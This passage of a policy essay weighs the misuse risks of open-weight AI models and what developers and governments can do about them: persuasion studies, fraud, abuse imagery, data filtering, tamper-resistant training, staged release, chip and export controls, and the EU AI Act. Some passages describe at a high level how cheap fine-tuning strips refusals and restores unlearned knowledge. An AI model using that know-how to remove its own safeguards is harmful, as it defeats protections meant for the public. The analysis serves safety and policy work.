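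A single open conversation moved support for a specific basic income proposal by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 1 point, too little to distinguish from zero. A more sensitive measure, which combined three questions, showed a small effect from covert persuasion, about a tenth the size of the effect from the open conversation.

The chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was meant to persuade never saw the subject mentioned, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested questions about the economy. Low exposure wasn't the only problem, since participants whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject were no more persuaded. Passing remarks seem to persuade people much less than arguments do. Participants also rated the persuading chatbot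 as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

Together, the two studies show that AI is very persuasive once someone sits through a conversation about the subject, but that getting people into that conversation is hard. This would be a problem for a company that wants to sway an election through its chatbot. It is less of a problem for a scammer, who can message a million strangers and work only on the few who reply.

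Hackenburg and colleagues tested only closed models. In a separate experiment by Velez and colleagues, one conversation with DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, was about two thirds as persuasive as one with Claude Sonnet 5. Much of this persuasive ability is therefore already available for download.

#### What counts as a defence

The most obvious defence is to tell people that they are talking to an AI. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which such labels made no difference to how persuasive the messages were, although most participants believed the labels. Education looks somewhat better. Velez and colleagues cite work by Reed Orchinik and David Rand in which a short lesson about AI helped protect people against political persuasion. But education has to reach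 each person separately, unlike a patch that one programmer can write for every copy of a browser.

Velez and colleagues also suggest that outsiders could audit public chatbots by asking the same questions repeatedly and checking whether the answers become more politicised. This can't work on a model that a propagandist runs on his own computer, because outsiders can't question it.

In politics, if rival campaigns can argue back with similar models, their efforts may largely cancel out. Velez and colleagues mention nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, a larger effect than that of the open conversation in their own study. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that whoever controls the best models will decide which positions they argue for. Open weights could help here, because no developer has that power over a model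 that others can download and modify.

Nobody from the bank is in the chat to contradict a scammer, so the defence usually has to come at the payment stage. A bank can delay an unusual transfer or phone the customer, whatever the scammer has said. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers whom scammers trick into making domestic transfers, which gives the banks a stronger motive to invest in prevention.

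### When the people harmed can't pay for defence

Sexual abuse imagery fails the fourth condition almost completely. The price argument for stability works only if the people under threat can pay for protection, and a child whose photograph someone copied from a school website can't. She also can't search the private computers on which people make such images, and she may never learn that the images exist.

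The developers, hosting sites and social networks that could reduce these harms don't suffer them. Some act anyway, out of conscience or because the law requires it, but how much they spend depends on reputation and penalties, which may have little to do with how much the victims suffer.

Better tools on both sides don't restore the balance either. Platforms catch much known abuse material by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of images that investigators have already identified, but a newly generated image has no fingerprint on file. Software designed to recognise new images by their content has to run somewhere the image passes through, so an offender who generates images on his own computer and keeps them there avoids it. Phishers leave when the average attack no longer makes money, but that limit doesn't apply to the many people who make these images without trying to earn anything.

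### No equilibrium, a harmful one, or a damaging transition

People who say that attackers and defenders won't balance out may mean any of three things. They may mean that there is no equilibrium, because one loss could end the contest or because one side keeps gaining. They may mean that there is an equilibrium, but one in which a great deal of harm continues. Or they may mean that a tolerable equilibrium exists, but that losses will be heavy on the way to it. For example, if losses from some crime triple for five years and then return to their old level, the new equilibrium is as good as the old one, but the extra losses equal what victims would normally lose in ten years.

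| Harm | Most plausible outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contagious biological weapons | No equilibrium to rely on | One success can be enough, and defences take months |
| Sexual abuse imagery | An equilibrium with high harm | The people harmed can't buy protection |
| Fraud | An equilibrium with high harm | New victims keep appearing, and banks bear only part of the loss |
| Political persuasion | A damaging transition, perhaps a mild one | Rivals can answer each other, but some will get good models first |
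| Hacking | A damaging transition | Defenders can fix flaws, but installing the fixes is slow |

These placements are judgements, and the one for fraud is the least certain. If most banks had to refund victims, fraud might belong with hacking, as a problem that gets worse before defenders catch up. For organisations that depend on abandoned software, hacking could belong with the harms for which the equilibrium argument is weakest, because nobody will write the missing patches.

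For biological weapons, the outcome depends on whether the technology for attack or for protection arrives first. Bostrom notes that a period of vulnerability ends once protection becomes good and cheap enough. If vaccines took weeks instead of months, and buildings filtered their air as routinely as cities filter their water, a new disease might cause a survivable outbreak, and the usual cycle of loss and adaptation could begin. Before then, a long period without an attack would look the same as an equilibrium until an attack succeeded.

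## What developers and governments can still change

Faster vaccines would protect people from a new disease whichever model the attacker used. Most other measures are narrower and either lengthen the lag between closed and open-weight models, reduce the number of attackers, or speed up defence.

| Option | When it acts | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Before release | The lag, but only for the filtered subject |
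| Training that resists tampering | Before release | The number of attackers, slightly |
| Testing and staged release | Before release | The lag, by weeks or months |
| Removal from hosting sites | After release | The number of casual attackers |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | After release | The number of attackers without their own hardware |
| Limits on chips and distillation | Before the next release | The lag of later models |
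| Procurement bans | After release | The speed of defence, for better or worse |
| Liability | After release | The lag if developers pay, the speed of defence if software makers pay |
| Investment in resilience | At any time | The speed of defence |

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Training a model to refuse leaves dangerous knowledge in its weights, and anyone who removes the refusal can use it. Developers can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model learns much less of it. The main evidence that this works comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They trained some models on all of the text and others on a version without documents related to biological threats. To find these documents, they searched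 for suspicious terms, and in some versions a small classifier then decided which of the flagged documents to remove.

The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, and the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). The filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

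The computing for the attack would cost only about $20 on a model of this size, at the price per operation DeepSeek reported for V3. Finding the 300 million tokens of text the attack requires is harder, since they would fill roughly 2,000 books. In a later review of the field, Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is.

Filtering required less than 1% as much computing as training, but it also removed many harmless documents. A more serious limit is that a filtered model can still use information included in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' model could answer a question when they supplied a relevant text with it, so an attacker with a search tool could recover some of what filtering removes. A filtered model may be worse at searching for information on the subjects removed from its training data, as people are with subjects they don't know, but Casper and colleagues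 know of no direct test of this in large models.

It is also unclear whether the result holds for the largest models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the study, and a larger model may learn a subject from the few documents that the filter misses. OpenAI also filtered gpt-oss's training data, and Wallace and colleagues found that the filtering did not work. OpenAI's filter may have been very different from the study's, but developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to explain why only one worked.

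Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can remove whole scientific fields but works poorly for narrow topics or for tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. They leave open whether it could work for hacking, where attack and defence require largely the same knowledge. A model has to recognise an exploitable flaw to help anyone fix it. Filtering is therefore most promising in biology, where a lasting safeguard matters most because a single successful attack could do great harm. Biologists would lose a useful tool, but most other users would hardly notice.

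### Making safeguards survive modification

Near the end of training, developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but a little more training can undo this. Researchers have tried to prevent this by making models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge or by simulating attacks during training. Outside testers usually break these methods within dozens of fine-tuning steps. The most resistant method that Casper and colleagues know of lasted several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

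Tse and colleagues cite a case in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples brought back knowledge that a model had supposedly unlearned. The unlearning had apparently hidden the knowledge without erasing it. A newer approach confines dangerous abilities to separate parts of a model during training and leaves those parts out of the published version, but researchers have shown this only in small models.

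A safeguard that takes a few hundred steps to remove won't stop a professional, who can then upload the modified model for amateurs to use. This kind of training is still at the research stage, and developers can't yet rely on it when deciding whether to publish a model.

### Testing and staged release

Testing is more mature, but many developers skip the most important test for open weights, which is to modify the model as an attacker would and then measure what it can do. In their review, published in March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release. Skipping this test is more serious for larger models. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing a model's safeguards increases its dangerous abilities more when the model is larger.

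Tse and colleagues recommend that developers set the danger threshold lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because nobody can restrict access to open weights after release. Under their three-zone scheme, a developer can publish a green model, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. They also want the threshold to depend on how well society can absorb the harm, so the same model might be acceptable in a country with good biological defences and unacceptable in one without them. This idea is sensible but awkward to apply, because a model published in the first country is also available in the second.

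Z.ai, whose staff helped write the framework, released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested it first, then other users got access through Z.ai's service, and the weights followed. This took only weeks, so it added little to the lag. Staging can do more if the developer is prepared to stop the release when a test goes badly, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer would do so.

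Some researchers hope to find a middle ground between closed and open models. A developer could publish most of a model's layers and keep the rest on its own servers, which would let it cut off abusers. But the user's computer would have to contact the server for every token, which is slow, and an attacker might reconstruct the missing layers if they were a small part of the model. Another approach is to publish an encrypted model that can run only on inputs its developer has encrypted. According to Casper and colleagues, existing software can do this only for models with tens of millions of parameters. Kimi K3 has at least 28,000 times as many.

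### What others can reach once copies exist

Removing a model from a hosting site mainly hinders casual users. To remove every model stripped of its refusals, the site would have to recognise them, and uploaders can rename and alter them. Researchers can often tell from a model's weights which model it was derived from, and developers can hide identifying marks in the weights, but Tse and colleagues say that people can defeat both methods with some effort. Sites also don't reliably carry a licence's restrictions over to modified versions.

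Nearly everyone lacks the hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K3 and would need a cloud company to do it. Cloud companies could check customers' identities, and those that run the model for their customers could also watch for attacks. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that policymakers rely too heavily on chip restrictions and underrate the places where people use AI, such as cloud services and identity systems. Customer checks would become less effective as smaller models improved. If models that fit on a gaming computer stay about a year behind the frontier, the checks would delay attackers' access to each new capability by roughly a year, and by less if attackers use stolen accounts or less scrupulous providers.

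Chip controls can delay future models, though they don't affect those already public. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, closes a gap that let Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad instead of buying them. Exporters now need a licence to supply overseas data centres that provide significant amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need a licence, with an exception for American companies.

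These controls have probably lengthened the lag, but they may also encourage open releases. A company short of chips struggles to serve millions of users while it trains its next model. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) gives this as one reason open release suits Chinese start-ups. If they publish the weights, other firms can supply the computers needed to serve users.

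Closed developers can also make distillation harder. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced several countermeasures in October, including one that stops users from editing a conversation's history to extract Claude's reasoning. If distillation is a large part of why Chinese developers catch up so quickly, such measures could lengthen their lag considerably, but nobody outside those companies knows how much it contributes.

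Liability works only against people whom a court can find and who have something to lose. Tse and colleagues say it is unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model to do harm. A developer that had to pay would have a reason to delay release or keep the model closed, unless it had no assets in the country where the victim sued. Liability for ordinary software may achieve more, because a company that has to pay when its customers are robbed has a reason to fix the flaws in its software. The EU's new product liability rules cover software, and member states must apply them from 9 December 2026. A separate EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will require makers to deal with flaws throughout a product's support period. Most of its duties are due to apply from December 2027.

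### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Their five findings, in brief, are:

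1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of this use is hard to track.
2. Companies choose them because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and no American open-weight model competes at that price and quality.
3. Much of China's apparent progress comes from copying the abilities of American models.
4. China distributes open weights deliberately, to make other countries dependent on them, and its developers have begun to charge for some uses.
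5. The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss ways in which their behaviour or security differs.

The chairs compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later spent $5 billion to "rip and replace". The comparison is fair about tracing, since a renamed model inside another product is harder to find than a radio mast. But the chairs estimate that replacing a model can take months, much less than the years it took to remove the equipment.

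Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, describes the main recommendations among the report's 12. The chairs want an American open-weight initiative, a standard for model provenance, and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models in a product. They also want Chinese models to be systematically evaluated and barred from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Other recommendations cover penalties for illicit copying, cooperation with allies and sharing threat information.

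Most of this concerns dependence on China rather than misuse by criminals. Bans tied to federal contracts wouldn't stop a gang from using GLM-5.3 to attack a hospital. The bans could make defence safer if Chinese models contain hidden weaknesses, but they could also slow it down. Hugging Face, for example, turned to a Chinese model after closed ones refused to analyse its break-in. A strong American replacement would solve that problem, but attackers could download it too. If it were better than the Chinese models, it would shorten the lag that other recommendations try to protect.

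The House Homeland Security Committee does give reasons to worry about misuse, including break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This would be one of the most serious cases so far, though, as in earlier DeepSeek cases, the attacker may have used DeepSeek's own service. The chairs also say that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in hacking. They rely partly on Anthropic's assessment of GLM-5.3, but Epoch AI's hacking index still showed a lag of about six months in October.

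The recommendations are not law. According to Zhou, as of mid-October the US had not banned Chinese open-weight models or put their developers on its trade blacklist over distillation, although Z.ai was already on it for other reasons. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* recounts that a rule issued in January 2025 would have controlled exports of some closed models' weights but excluded published weights. The government never enforced the rule and repealed it in November 2026. Any future licensing of weights could face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026), Vagle considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into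 a licensing system either way.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would cover overseas deployment of models with restricted technology, but not access offered to foreigners through websites, apps or APIs. One stated aim is to prevent misuse by systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own.

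The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, so the controls would not apply to Kimi K3 as published. It proposes simplified licensing for other open-source exports, but even a simplified licence might give the commerce ministry a formal opportunity to delay or refuse a future release. The draft would also prohibit some exports outright. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, mentions the core technologies of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. The public consultation closed on 15 November, and exporters must register certain transfers until the final rules arrive.

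Webster argues that Beijing can already stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, by law or otherwise. He infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Open models win users, goodwill and perhaps cloud customers for China, and undercut expensive American rivals. He doubts that fear of dissidents will end open releases, because the state already monitors the platforms that dissidents would need to reach people, but a serious threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests might. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in July that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

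### Open models under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from some of the required documentation, but it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, test it adversarially and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

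Epoch AI's estimates put DeepSeek V4-Pro's training almost exactly at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so an error of a few per cent could determine whether the model is presumed to pose systemic risk. As algorithms improve, developers will also be able to build equally dangerous models with less computing, although the European Commission can designate models below the threshold.

Commission guidelines from 2025 also deny the exemption to models whose licences require some commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that new Chinese licences contain such terms for some large users, so developers who release models under them may have to provide the full documentation.

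Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider, with a provider's legal duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The House report says that stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3 takes a few thousand dollars of computing, which is far less than a third. The Act therefore imposes substantial duties on a company that builds a powerful open-weight model but none of a provider's duties on the person who strips its safeguards. Criminal law may still apply if that person can be found.

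### Why a restriction stops at the border

A government can punish companies that have staff, assets or customers in its territory. The EU AI Act covers foreign developers that offer models in Europe, and the Commission can order them to withdraw a model, but a developer that does no business there can ignore the order. Europeans could also keep using the copies they already had.

The US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 did not reach two foreign developers that released models within two days of it. Lawfare calls the order the first US export control on an AI model itself instead of the chips that train it. The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence with almost no conditions and advertised it as available across borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Both releases came too soon after the order for the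 models to have been trained in response to it.

Corgea's *The Crypto Wars Are Back* compares the order with the US controls on encryption that collapsed in the 1990s, and argues that such rules restrain only the people who least need it. But strong encryption mostly protects its users, whereas a hacking model can also be used to attack other people. An essay in Just Security likewise predicts that controls on open models will be easy to get around, and proposes choosing a form of release to suit each model's risks. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, is more hopeful that controls can work at the right chokepoints. For a model's weights, the last good chokepoint is before publication, in the developer's own country.

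If the US banned its companies from publishing weights, the lag would hardly change, because Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models. A Chinese ban would probably lengthen it at once. Attackers would keep the models they had but would have to wait for a developer elsewhere to publish a better one. A joint rule would be harder to avoid than either ban alone. In September 2026, according to AsiaOne, the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Agreeing on which models neither country may publish would be a much larger step.

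### Restriction or resilience

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that governments should keep the most dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists, much as they do with materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Toh and Jain's 2026 case against publishing the weights of the most capable models depends on the developer's ability to step in after release. Both arguments are strongest when a first successful attack would leave defenders no chance to learn from it.

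The policy writer Dean Ball makes an economic case against open weights. According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), he fears that free models will destroy the investment needed to reach the frontier. The essay replies that customers will keep paying for the best models if those are worth the price, and that if they stop paying, this is ordinary competition. This reply works better as economics than as security policy, because if competition from free models left closed developers unable to afford a lead, defenders would lose the warning that the lead gives them.

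In *Nonproliferation is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works at CSET, describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and when it becomes cheap and widely available. The buffer exists because the first model with a new capability is expensive to build, unlike a defender-first window, which is a delay that a developer chooses. Toner thinks that trying to stop the spread permanently would require increasingly intrusive controls, because falling costs let more people train such a model every year. She wants governments to use the warning each buffer gives them to prepare instead, for example by improving outbreak detection and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

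Supporters of restriction can reply that the buffer may be too short. Suppose a new capability spreads after six months but defenders need 18 to prepare for it, which leaves them exposed for a year. Delaying the spread by six months would halve the exposure, and so would cutting the preparation time to 12 months. The delay helps only with that capability, while a faster way to distribute patches or vaccines also helps with later ones. But a developer can postpone a release immediately, while a vaccine factory takes much longer to build. Delay and preparation therefore work better together than their advocates sometimes suggest, as long as defenders use the extra time to prepare.

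Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), put more weight on resilience and object more strongly to restriction. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did, which would leave time to adapt. They also think defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. A model writing an email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from phishing, but an email filter or a bank may have that context. In their view, restriction is hard to enforce and makes society more fragile, because it leaves everyone dependent on a few companies and exposed to their failures.

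However, open weights can create the same fragility. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products use a few open-weight models, a flaw in one model spreads to every product that uses it, and the developer can't make anyone install a fix. The forecast of gradual change is also less reassuring about misuse than about the economy, because a criminal can try a new tool immediately, while a hospital may take years to adopt it safely.

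The most serious objection to restriction is that it concentrates power. If only a few companies and governments hold the strongest models, they decide who may use them and for what. The June order showed how quickly such a decision can take effect, and Corgea points out that the order cut off even Anthropic employees who weren't US citizens. A licensing office could also protect established companies from competitors or favour a government's friends.

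Supporters of restriction have two good replies to the objection that it concentrates power. First, publishing weights doesn't distribute power evenly, since few people can afford to run Kimi K3 themselves. Second, a restriction can be narrow. If a developer filters dangerous biology out of the training data and publishes the resulting model, everyone still gets a capable model that nobody can take away. This avoids most of the concentration of power, but somebody still has to decide what counts as dangerous, and the restriction fails if one capable developer publishes an unfiltered model.

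In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as better air filtering, secure software and tools for checking claims online. He wants to avoid both central control and a free-for-all. Clean air, for example, protects a building's occupants without anyone having to decide who may own a language model. But somebody must pay for these defences before the danger is obvious, which people have been reluctant to do even after a pandemic.

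In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin also suggested that if liability rules proved too weak, the world should be able to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two to gain time in an emergency. His proposal applies to industrial-scale hardware, so it could delay the next frontier model, but small models that people had already downloaded would keep running on their laptops.
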